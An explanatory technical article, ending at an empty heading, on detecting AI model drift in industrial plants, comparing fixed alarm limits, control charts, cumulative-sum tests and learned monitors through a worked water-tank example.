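# Detecting AI model drift in cyber-physical systems: learned behaviour monitoring, safe operating bounds and static thresholds

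## Background: AI models in physical systems and how they drift

A cyber-physical system is a physical system that computers measure and control, such as a water plant, a power grid or a robot. AI models now forecast demand, recommend repairs and, in some plants, set pumps and valves directly. Model drift is the decline in a model's accuracy as the system, or the data from it, becomes different from what the model was trained on. A bad forecast can lead to an overfilled tank or a spoiled batch, and monitoring is meant to detect drift before that happens.

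The oldest kind of monitor is the static threshold, a fixed limit that triggers an alarm or an action when a measured value crosses it. A behaviour-based monitor learns the system's normal behaviour from data and flags departures from it. Other checks examine the AI model's inputs, its errors, or the file that stores it. Operators can also set safe operating bounds, the range of states and commands within which the system may run. They can enforce these bounds by blocking commands that would take the system outside them before those commands reach the equipment.

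### Where AI sits in a plant

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes cyber-physical systems as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components" in its glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control the physical components. NIST's draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (September 2026) lists industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and physical access control among its examples.

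Engineers often sort a plant's equipment into the layers of the Purdue model, which run from sensors at the bottom to office networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) maps AI uses to these layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. Field devices at the bottom supply the data. Just above them, some programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that control a pump or a valve) run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing. Supervisory software one level up uses models to help detect early signs of equipment trouble, and models at site level predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Large language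 models are mostly used in the business networks at the top.

In most of these uses, a person or a conventional controller stands between the model and the process, but in some the model controls the process directly. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of automation technology, announced that several AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power. Water utilities are moving the same way more cautiously. A Water Research Foundation project will test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine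 Learning To Wastewater Disinfection*.

The more directly a model controls equipment, the less time a monitor has to detect drift. A drifting maintenance forecast may lead a technician to replace a bearing too early, whereas a drifting controller acts on its error at every step. CISA and its partners warn that problems in such active systems can escalate before operators notice them.

### A tank as running example

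The calculations from here on use a small invented plant. Its water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and an AI scheduler sets the inflow to hold the level at 3.0 m while customers draw water out. A sensor reads the level every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour and 8,640 times a day. In normal running, the readings scatter around 3.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. Fixed alarms are set at 2.0 m and 4.0 m, and the tank overflows at 4.5 m.

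The level h follows from a balance of volumes:

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / 10

with flows in cubic metres per hour and h in metres. If the scheduler sends in 1 cubic metre an hour too much, the level climbs 0.1 m an hour. Between one reading and the next that is 0.28 mm, about a seventieth of the noise, so no single pair of readings can reveal it. The upper alarm, meanwhile, stands 1.0 m above the normal level, or 50 standard deviations. Noise will practically never set it off. Between that alarm and a spill there is room for 5 cubic metres of water.

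### What can change: the plant, the model, the monitor

Suppose the scheduler works from inputs x (the hour, the weekday, the air temperature) and produces an inflow f(x). Call y the inflow that would in fact have held the level. The model's expected squared error is then

∫∫ (y − f(x))² · p(y | x) · p(x) dy dx

where p(x) describes how often each set of inputs occurs and p(y | x) describes which inflow is right for given inputs. The expression has three ingredients, and the error can grow through any of them.

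Covariate drift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. At the tank, a heatwave brings temperatures that were rare in the scheduler's training data, although people respond to heat as they always would have. Covariate drift is also well documented in chip factories. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) studies models that predict the quality of a silicon wafer from sensor readings on the machine that processes it. Equipment ageing shifts the data gradually, while maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration problems shift it abruptly. These shifts can gradually reduce a model's accuracy or make its predictions fail suddenly. In the paper's factory data, the sensor readings rose gradually over time.

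Concept drift is a change in p(y | x). For example, suppose a pipe below the tank starts to leak 1 cubic metre an hour. The hour, weekday and temperature inputs follow the same pattern as before, but the correct inflow for any combination of them is now 1 cubic metre an hour higher. The scheduler still outputs the old inflow, so the tank level falls by 0.1 m an hour.

Model change is a change in f, which happens when someone replaces or alters the model through an update, an error or tampering. A supplier might install a new version of the scheduler that it had trained on another town's consumption. Most updates are meant to improve the model, so accuracy need not fall, and a model change may or may not bring model drift. In some products the model also changes by design. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes RLTune, a water-plant optimiser which its maker unveiled in 2026, and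 which keeps learning in operation and works alongside the existing controls. An operator of such a system learns nothing just from seeing that the model differs from last month's.

In practice, different kinds of drift can occur together. A level sensor that begins to read high shifts the inputs of any model that uses it, which looks like covariate drift, but it also changes the correct answer for a given reading. Covariate drift alone may be harmless. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) examines this in a digital twin, a computer model that runs in parallel with a machine, in this case for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Its detector tracks the gradient, meaning how strongly and in which direction each new data point would change the model's parameters. If the model has captured the true relation between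 inputs and outputs, a shift in inputs alone doesn't change the average gradient. But a model that has seen only a limited range of operation can be wrong outside it, and then a shift in inputs alone can change the gradient too. An alarm may therefore indicate that the process has changed or that the model never learned this region of operation.

The terms for drift also vary between papers. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) lists "data drift", "feature drift" and "source 1 concept drift" as names for covariate drift, and "dataset shift" for the case where both distributions change at once. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, uses "concept drift" as the general term and treats covariate drift as its "virtual" form. Anyone comparing two detectors therefore has to check which kind of change each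 was tested on.

*CaDrift* also classifies drift by speed. Abrupt drift happens within one time step, as when a crew swaps a pump overnight. Incremental drift changes conditions a little at every step, as when a filter slowly fouls. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist before the new one takes over, as might happen when a plant alternates between two suppliers' chemicals until the old stock runs out. Recurrent drift brings back an old condition, as happens each summer.

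The monitor can also be out of date. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that drift detection compares current operating data with reference data, often the training data of the model in service. The monitor's reference for normal behaviour consists of these reference data and the statistics fitted to them. If the plant has changed legitimately but the reference has not been updated, the monitor raises false alarms. If someone refits the reference on data that already contain the drift, the alarms stop even though the drift remains.

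The distinction matters because *Update Opacity* lists investigation, retraining and rollback as responses to a detection, and they suit different causes. Rolling back to the previous version fixes a bad update but doesn't help with a leak, because the previous version was also trained on data from the town without leaks.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The voluntary guidance that CISA, the Australian centre and their partners published on 3 December 2025 is the closest thing operators have to an official statement on drift. Its description of AI model drift covers both data that the initial training data do not represent (covariate drift) and changes to the production process (concept drift).

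The agencies ask operators to inventory AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and keep a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour. They also recommend safe operating bounds for OT devices to detect AI drift, model changes affecting safety or performance, and security risks. The agencies say that as an operator's processes mature, software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints [fixed values] to anomaly detection" of more sophisticated faults.

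To monitor an AI system well, operators should know what false positives and false negatives to expect from it, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. When real events are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Operators should also set thresholds for switching to a non-AI fallback, such as conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's outputs drop below performance or safety requirements.

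The guidance gives a modest worked example, in which a machine-learning system with read-only access to plant data recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. A monitor uses statistical process control to look for outliers in the predicted downtime. This method compares each new value with limits computed from past values, commonly three standard deviations either side of the mean. The monitor checks the AI's output, not the equipment, and it still applies a limit, though one derived from data.

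Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, went further than the guidance. He praised a "shift from static thresholds to behavior-based oversight" and called it essential for defending cyber-physical systems. Sivesind (2025), in *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*, printed the comment the day after the guidance was published, and SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* carried it too. Darktrace sells behaviour-based detection and contributed to the guidance. The agencies wrote "can shift", tied the shift to the operator's maturity, and kept thresholds for both safe behaviour and fallback. They gave no test results, acceptable false alarm rate or time limit for detecting drift. Experiments are needed to determine whether learned monitors do better than fixed limits.

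NIST has since begun work on a companion document for critical infrastructure. Its April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives as one example a plant-monitoring AI that operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". This is close to the digital-twin problem above. A model can be trusted within the range where someone has checked it, and a monitor should detect when the plant leaves that range. NIST is inviting contributions, and the note does not yet describe how to do this monitoring.

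### How tests score a detector

Most tests label every time step as normal or as part of an event, run the detector, and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are event steps with an alarm and false negatives (FN) are event steps without one. False positives (FP) are normal steps with an alarm, and true negatives (TN) are normal steps without one. The usual measures follow:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal time steps on which the monitor raises an alarm.
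- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of event steps that it catches.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alarms that are real.
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is high only if both parts are.

If the tank leaks for one hour in a day, 360 of that day's 8,640 readings are taken during the leak and the other 8,280 are normal. A monitor that raises an alarm on 270 of the leak readings and 83 of the normal ones has a recall of 0.75, a false positive rate of 1.0%, a precision of 0.76 (270/353) and an F1 score of 0.76.

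These scores do not show how long the first alarm was delayed. The 90 missed readings could all fall in the first 15 minutes, making the alarm 15 minutes late, or they could be scattered through an hour in which the alarm came immediately. Recall would be the same in both cases. For slow drift, this delay often matters more than the share of steps caught, but a test that reports only F1 does not measure it.

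### The test plants

Researchers rarely get to break a working utility, so the published comparisons lean on a few test plants and data sets:

- **SWaT** (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant with six stages at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its best-known data set covers seven days of normal running and four days with staged attacks.
- **WADI** (Water Distribution) is a scaled-down supply network at the same university, with tanks that stand in for a town's consumers. Its data cover fourteen normal days and two with attacks.
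- **HAI** is a South Korean test plant that joins a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a simulation of power generation. Its operators have released several versions of the data, all with staged attacks.
- **BATADAL** (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) was a competition on a simulated water network with seven tanks. Teams received hourly readings and had to find the periods in which an attacker had interfered.

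In all four, the events are attacks on the plant in which someone falsifies a sensor reading or forces a pump on. Conventional control logic runs the process, so there is no AI scheduler that could drift. The results show how well a detector detects departures from the normal behaviour it has learned, and a drifting AI controller would also cause such departures once its errors affected the water. But staged attacks start at a definite moment and mostly end within hours, while filter fouling or pump ageing may take months, so a high score on SWaT is at best indirect evidence that a detector would catch drift.

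## Fixed limits: what a static threshold detects

Plants use four kinds of static threshold: operator alarms on a value, operator alarms on how fast a value changes, automatic trips that stop the process, and control-chart limits that engineers calculate from past readings. They differ in who sets the threshold and on what evidence, and this largely determines which departures each can detect.

### Operator alarms

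The alarm standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An alarm limit therefore belongs at the value where the operator has to act, which may be far from where readings first become unusual.

Many control systems offer five or more limits for a single signal, including high-high, high, low, low-low and rate of change. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* advises against switching them all on. Staff from operations, process control, maintenance and safety should review each one, and a single high limit may be enough for a temperature. The International Society of Automation (ISA) says such a review must define, among other things, each alarm's setpoint, the consequence it guards against and the action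 the operator should take.

For tanks the setpoint is a matter of arithmetic. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, starts from the level at which the tank would spill or suffer damage and works downwards:

limit = next level up − fastest rise × response time

In one of its examples, the fuel level can rise 2.43 m an hour, and the company allows ten minutes to stop the flow, a cautious figure based on timed emergency drills. The level can rise 0.4 m in that time. Damage occurs at 20.4 m, so the high-high alarm is set at 20.0 m, the high alarm at 19.6 m and the normal fill level at 19.2 m.

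The 4.0 m alarm on the running example's tank fits the same rule. The tank overflows at 4.5 m. If the pumps can deliver at most 30 cubic metres an hour more than customers draw, the level rises by up to 3 m an hour, so it passes 4.0 m at least ten minutes before the tank overflows. This calculation doesn't take sensor noise into account, so the limit ends up far outside the noise and the alarm reacts only to large departures.

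Suppose the AI scheduler drifts and sends 1 cubic metre an hour too much into the tank. The alarm sounds after ten hours, five hours before the tank overflows. That is ample time to prevent a spill, but ten hours is a long time for the drift to go undetected. If the level stops rising at 3.9 m, the alarm never sounds.

A rate-of-change limit can react sooner if the engineer chooses a suitable interval. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or 0.028 m, however far apart they are. Over ten seconds, the excess water raises the level by much less than this noise, but over an hour it adds 0.1 m. An alarm on any hourly change above 0.085 m (three standard deviations) would go off on about 70% of readings once the fault had lasted an hour. But this limit works only if the level is normally steady from hour to hour, which is not the case in many tanks.

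### Trips in separate safety systems

A trip acts without waiting for an operator, for instance by closing a valve. The process industries' standard for such systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511-1. IEC (2003) requires a hazard and risk assessment first. Engineers then write a safety specification that includes the trip points, the required response time and the maximum acceptable spurious trip rate. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition of the standard.

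Under the 2003 text, a control system that does not meet the standard must be "separate and independent" enough not to compromise the safety system. Designers may credit such a control system with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten. An AI scheduler would normally be part of this control system. If the separation is real, a drifting scheduler can push the level up to the trip point but cannot move that point or switch off the trip.

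Automatic action also needs a smaller margin. In another example from the fuel-storage guidance, a trip that stops a flow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour within two minutes needs a margin of only 0.08 m below the overfill level.

A fixed limit is only as reliable as the reading it checks, and the reading from a frozen gauge can look normal. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulator's account of the explosion's causes, the gauge on a tank filling with petrol froze at 3:05 in the morning. The displayed level stayed below all three of the gauge's alarm limits, so none of the alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have shut off the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00.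 Control room staff routinely relied on the alarms, so the supervisor had no warning that the tank was overfilling.

### Control charts and average run length

The joint guidance's maintenance example uses statistical process control, whose usual tool is the control chart. The chart's limits are usually set three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the past mean. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the false-alarm risk behind this custom "purely arbitrary" and leaves management to decide how much risk to accept. For the tank, the three-sigma limits are 2.94 m and 3.06 m.

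Let q be the probability that a reading falls outside the limits. If the readings are independent, the average number of readings up to and including the first alarm, called the average run length, is 1/q. For normally distributed noise, q is 0.0027 while nothing is wrong, so the average run length is 370 readings. At one reading every ten seconds, the chart gives a false alarm about once an hour, or 23 times a day. The time between false alarms varies a lot. In simulations described in *Shewhart ARL*, by the statistics software company SigmaXL, half of the false alarms came within 257 readings, which on the tank is 43 minutes.

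If the level settles 2 cm too high, a shift of one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. q rises to 0.0228, and the first alarm comes after 44 readings on average, a little over seven minutes. After a shift of 6 cm, half the readings exceed the limit, and the first alarm comes after two readings on average.

The trade-off between false alarms and delay depends on how the chart uses the readings. NIST warns that a process can be out of control even when every point lies within the limits, for example when 25 points in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below it. Extra rules flag such patterns. The table applies SigmaXL's average run lengths to the tank's ten-second readings.

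| Chart on the tank level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a 2 cm shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, three-sigma limits | 62 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Averages of four readings, three-sigma limits | 4.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Single readings, three-sigma limits plus seven pattern rules | 15 minutes | under 2 minutes |

Averaging is the best option in the table because it improves both columns. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations over time, detect small shifts even sooner. SigmaXL gives a figure of about 10 readings to detect a one-sigma shift, at the same false-alarm rate as the plain chart.

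A drifting scheduler would shift the level gradually, though. An excess of 1 cubic metre an hour takes 12 minutes to raise it by 2 cm. Adding up the alarm probabilities along the climb gives an even chance of an alarm within about 12 minutes on the single-reading chart, compared with ten hours for the 4.0 m limit. But this alarm looks just like the 23 false ones the chart produces every day.

These figures assume that the noise is normal, the readings are independent, and the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. None of these assumptions holds in real plants. With strongly skewed noise, SigmaXL reports that the average run length before a false alarm drops from 370 readings to 54.6. For the tank, that is one false alarm every nine minutes on average.

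Dependence between readings is the more likely problem in a tank, because a surface wave can last longer than ten seconds and push several readings the same way. Engineers often estimate sigma from the differences between neighbouring readings. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.7, this estimate is √(1 − 0.7), or 55%, of the true value. Limits set at three estimated sigmas then lie only 1.64 true standard deviations from the mean, and one reading in ten sets off an alarm. Widening the limits to stop these alarms doesn't restore the original detection speed. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021), which studies a chart for the ratio of two measurements, holds the false-alarm rate constant and finds that stronger correlation over time delays detection. Averaging four neighbouring readings also helps less than the table suggests, because correlated readings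 partly repeat each other.

### Where fixed limits break down

The running example has a constant normal level, which suits fixed limits. Suppose instead that the utility fills the tank to 3.6 m overnight, when electricity is cheap, and lets it fall to 2.4 m by evening. A level of 2.4 m is then normal at eight in the evening and a sign of serious trouble at five in the morning, but a single low limit has to allow it at both times. A control chart with limits calculated from all the readings has the same problem. If the daily cycle is a sine wave, the standard deviation is 0.42 m and the three-sigma limits are 1.73 m and 4.27 m, which are wider than the operator alarms. Seasonal demand causes the same problem over a year.

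One remedy is to change the limits with the plant's operating state. Alford (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, describes control systems that adjust alarm settings this way automatically. According to the safety consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board cited the lack of such state-based alarms among the contributing factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

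Other faults leave every individual signal within its normal range. Give the tank a simple controller that corrects the scheduler's inflow to hold the level at 3.0 m, and let a pipe spring a leak of 1 cubic metre an hour. The controller adds 1 cubic metre an hour and the level stays where it was. The higher inflow is nothing unusual for a busy hour. The leak appears only in the balance between the signals:

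inflow − metered consumption − 10 · dh/dt

This is close to 0 in a sound tank and close to 1 in the leaking one. The same controller can also hide drift in an AI model. If the scheduler's forecasts get steadily worse, the controller compensates, and the level looks normal until the controller runs out of pump capacity.

Fixed limits can cover such cases if someone anticipates them. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, which lists definitions from the alarm standard IEC 62682, includes alarms on calculated values and on a controller's output. An alarm on the balance would catch the leak, and one on the size of the controller's correction would catch the drifting scheduler. At Buncefield, the tank gauging software could compare a tank's intended and actual movements and raise an alarm if they differed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that this function does not appear to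 have been set up correctly for the tank that overflowed. Nobody writes a limit for every pair of signals either, because the number of pairs grows quickly and 50 signals already form 1,225.

Slow sensor faults are even harder to detect. Suppose the level sensor drifts downward by 1 cm a week while the controller holds the reading at 3.0 m. The true level then rises 1 cm a week, passing 4.0 m after 100 weeks and overflowing after 150. The readings stay scattered around 3.0 m throughout, so no limit on this sensor, however tight, can detect the fault. Detecting it requires a second sensor or a comparison with the flows.

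### Static and dynamic thresholds

A dynamic threshold changes while the plant runs, but the term covers two rather different things. State-based limits switch between values that engineers wrote down in advance, say one pair for night filling and another for daytime. They work like several static thresholds with a timetable. Other dynamic thresholds recalculate themselves from recent data. Aghaei Attar, Fabarisov and colleagues, in *Improving Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Dynamic Threshold*, give a common form:

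T = μ + z · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent smoothed residuals (the differences between predicted and measured values), and z sets how far above the mean the threshold lies. Their own version also adjusts z between 2 and 10 as data come in.

Aghaei Attar and colleagues tested a new dynamic threshold on sensor data from an exoskeleton, a wearable robot, after injecting faults into the data. With a deep-learning model making the predictions, a baseline threshold that assumes a normal distribution reached an F1 score of 67.8%, an existing dynamic threshold 79.1% and the new one 84.7%. The evaluation, which they call preliminary, suggests that the choice of threshold can matter a good deal even when the predictions are sound. But the faults were in the exoskeleton's data, not in an AI model that had drifted. They also gave no false positive rates for the comparison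 and did not include a limit of the kind engineers derive from a hazard analysis.

A self-adjusting threshold can adjust to the fault it is meant to detect. A monitor could apply the formula to the tank's raw level, with z = 3 and the past hour's readings, plus a matching lower threshold. When the scheduler starts to overfill by 1 cubic metre an hour, this monitor raises about five alarms in the first hour instead of the usual one. After that, all the readings it uses come from the climb. Their mean trails the current level by 5 cm, but the climb has also increased the standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.5 cm, so the upper threshold lies 5.5 cm above the current level and rises with it. About one reading in 355 exceeds it, which is close to the false-alarm rate of a healthy tank. An operator who dismissed the first five alarms would get no further sign of the fault from this monitor in the 14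 hours before the tank overflowed.

The 4.0 m alarm limit is fixed, so the alarm sounds after ten hours whatever the recent data look like. It needs no training data, so it works on the day a plant opens, whereas even a simple control chart first needs a stretch of normal readings. An auditor can also check a fixed limit. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* covers documented justification for alarms, management of change and audits. Under the OPC Foundation's published alarm model, any change to a limit should leave an audit record, and software can compare the limits in service with a master list and restore any that differ. If a threshold is recalculated every ten seconds, an auditor can check its formula and settings but has no single approved value to compare it with.

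## Learned models of normal behaviour: from prediction to alarm

The 4.0 m alarm compares the level itself with a limit. A behaviour-based monitor also uses a threshold, but applies it to an anomaly score, a single number that measures how far the readings are from what a model of normal behaviour predicts. A level of 2.4 m can then raise an alarm at five in the morning but not in the evening, without anyone setting a limit for each hour.

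Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set out the steps from readings to alarm for industrial control systems. Slightly simplified, they are:

- expected readings: ŷ = F(X)
- residual: r = y − ŷ
- anomaly score: s = g(r)
- alarm if s > τ

Here X is the model's input, usually recent readings, and F is the model, which engineers fit to normal data. y is the sensor reading, g is the rule that turns the residuals into one number, and τ is the threshold. Engineers can change any one of these without changing the others.

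### Normal data and the model

Someone has to decide what counts as normal before fitting a model. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, trained detectors on the normal recording from the SWaT plant. They removed its first six hours, when the plant was starting up, and left out the chemical analysers, whose baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. Including the analysers would probably have caused constant false alarms, but without them the detectors miss any fault that shows only in the water chemistry.

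Data assumed to be normal may also contain unnoticed faults. If the pipe below the tank was already leaking when the utility collected its data, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem.

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) used the first 80% of their data to fit the model, the next 10% to set the threshold and the last 10% to test the model. They did not shuffle the readings, because shuffling could leak information about later readings into the training data.

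Some models predict the next readings from earlier ones. *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) did this for a simulated water tank, using a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past inputs. During a simulated blockage, the first abnormal readings were still within the usual range and were abnormal only given the readings before them, so checking each reading alone would have missed them. A plant with little data can use a forecasting model already trained on large collections of other time series, as Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) do in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*. The plant then only has to supply a record of past forecast errors.

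A model's inputs matter as much as its type for detecting drift, and even an accurate forecaster can be nearly useless for this purpose. Suppose the scheduler overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre an hour. A model that predicts each level from the one ten seconds earlier is off by only 0.28 mm on average, however high the level climbs, because its input climbs too. A model that predicts the level from the hour and the weekday is off by 10 cm after an hour.

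### The Mahalanobis distance

With many signals, the residual is a list of numbers, and the score has to combine them. Adding up their squares ignores two things: some signals are noisier than others, and some normally deviate together. The squared Mahalanobis distance takes both into account:

D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the normal residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and how each pair varies together. For two signals with correlation ρ, whose residuals lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means, this becomes:

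D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

This score can detect the leak that the tank's controller masked by pumping in an extra cubic metre an hour. Suppose hourly inflow and metered consumption each average 20 cubic metres, with a standard deviation of 4, and have a correlation of 0.998 because the controller adjusts inflow to match consumption. The simplest model predicts 20 for both every hour.

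In a busy hour, both flows are 28, two standard deviations above their means, and D² is 4.0. In an hour with the leak, inflow is 21 and consumption is 20. Both values are ordinary, but D² is 15.6 because inflow and consumption almost never differ by that much. If the flows were normally distributed, only one hour in 100 without a leak would score above 9.21, so a threshold there would raise an alarm for the leak but not for the busy hour.

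The covariance matrix covers every pair of signals, so engineers don't have to write a limit for each pair. But they must estimate the matrix, and small errors matter when signals are closely correlated. If the estimated correlation were 0.996 instead of 0.998, the leak would score only 7.8 and the monitor would miss it. Shi and colleagues, who use half of D² as their score, stabilise the estimate with shrinkage, a standard method that pulls the covariances towards a simpler pattern.

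### Principal components and autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of signals that account for most of the normal variation. In the two-flow example, inflow and consumption rise and fall together with demand. This shared movement is the first component and accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The difference between the flows accounts for the rest.

A PCA monitor keeps the main components and computes two scores. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives them for readings y that engineers have scaled to mean zero and variance one:

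T² = yᵀ B Λ⁻¹ Bᵀ y

Q = yᵀ (I − B Bᵀ) y

The columns of B are the retained components, Λ holds their variances and I is the identity matrix. T² measures how far the readings have moved along the usual patterns. Q is the squared error left when the monitor rebuilds the readings from those patterns alone. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes Q as an indicator of novel events that break the correlations in the model.

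The busy hour has a T² of 4.0 and a Q of zero. The hour with the leak has a T² of 0.016, but its Q is 0.031, about 16 times the normal average of 0.002. A high T² means that the plant is running unusually far along a known pattern, which roughly corresponds to covariate drift, while a high Q means that a relation between signals has changed, which roughly corresponds to concept drift.

*OperAItor* (2026), an AI system for keeping a simulated chemical plant running through faults, has a PCA monitor with 42 inputs. These include controller outputs as well as 34 process measurements, so the monitor can detect unusual control action even when the measurements stay normal. It was fitted to 3,040 samples from about 25 hours of simulated normal running. More than 1% of these samples exceeded the theoretical 99% limit for T², 42.1, so *OperAItor* uses the observed 99th percentile, 67.9, instead.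 The monitor confirms a fault only after three samples in a row exceed a limit, which adds a minute of delay but filters out isolated spikes. It also ranks the variables by their contribution to the score, which gives the operator a place to start looking.

PCA can represent only linear relations, and in its basic form it treats every sample separately. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* also tests a dynamic version that adds readings from five seconds earlier as inputs.

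An autoencoder can learn curved relations too. This neural network compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. During training, it learns to keep the error small on normal data. In operation, the error serves as the score:

s = (1/p) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where p is the number of values, xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction. The detector that Nijsse and colleagues use takes ten successive readings of each signal, five seconds apart. It compresses these several hundred values to 24 numbers and expands them again. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on separate normal data.

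The autoencoder's 24 numbers are meant to be enough to reconstruct the patterns of normal running but not unfamiliar ones. However, it may reconstruct some abnormal readings quite well. Koistinen and colleagues point out that reconstruction error alone cannot ensure that normal operation and attacks can be told apart.

Averaging over many signals can also hide a fault in one of them. If the squared error of one signal out of 51 rises to 51 times its usual value, the average only about doubles. Scoring by the largest error instead avoids this, but then a single noisy sensor can set off the alarm.

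### Cumulative-sum tests

The scores so far use one time step or a short window. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes such "stateless" tests from "stateful" ones, which keep track of past residuals. The best-known stateful test is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), alarm if Cₜ > h

Here zₜ is the current deviation, measured in standard deviations. The test subtracts the allowance k at every step, which keeps the sum near zero in normal running. The threshold is h. A second sum does the same for downward deviations.

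For the tank, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the test keeps a running total. It adds the distance of each reading above 3.01 m, subtracts the distance of each reading below it, and raises an alarm once the total passes 10 cm. If the level settles 2 cm too high, the total grows by 1 cm per reading on average, so the alarm should come after about ten readings. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact average number of readings before an alarm, and the table below compares these averages with those of the three-sigma chart.

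| Shift in the tank level | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370.40 readings (62 minutes) | 465.44 readings (78 minutes) |
| 1 cm (0.5 sigma) | 155.22 readings (26 minutes) | 38.00 readings (6 minutes) |
| 2 cm (1 sigma) | 43.89 readings (7 minutes) | 10.38 readings (under 2 minutes) |
| 6 cm (3 sigma) | 2.00 readings (20 seconds) | 2.57 readings (26 seconds) |

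The cumulative sum does better in every row but the last. SigmaXL sets h to 4.77 instead of 5 to match the plain chart's false-alarm rate. The usual choice for k is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. According to lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*, this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms.

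A false alarm every 78 minutes still means about 19 a day, but a higher h makes them rarer with little added detection delay. For h = 5, a standard approximation gives 469 readings between false alarms and 10.3 readings to detect a 2 cm shift, close to the values in the table. For h = 10, it gives about 71,000 and 20. Doubling h therefore increases the time between false alarms from 78 minutes to eight days, while the detection delay grows from under two minutes to a little over three.

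This also helps with gradual drift. When the scheduler overfills by 1 cubic metre an hour, the level takes six minutes to rise 1 cm, and the sum starts to grow steadily only after that. Without noise, it would pass h = 10 after about 12 minutes. The three-sigma chart took about as long to reach a 50% chance of an alarm, and it gave 23 false alarms a day.

As with the control chart, these figures hold only if the readings are independent. The test relies on random errors cancelling out, and errors that persist from one reading to the next don't cancel. With a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring readings, the eight days between false alarms would shrink to less than an hour. The international standard for these charts, ISO's *Control charts*, treats serial dependence as a special situation.

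A model can remove some of the dependence. If a utility fills a tank every night, a cumulative sum of the raw level would raise an alarm every night, but a cumulative sum of the residuals from a model that accounts for the time of day would not. The model must be accurate, though. If it predicts a level 1 cm too low, the test with h = 5 will raise an alarm after about six minutes, just as it would if the tank had really changed.

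### Conformal thresholds

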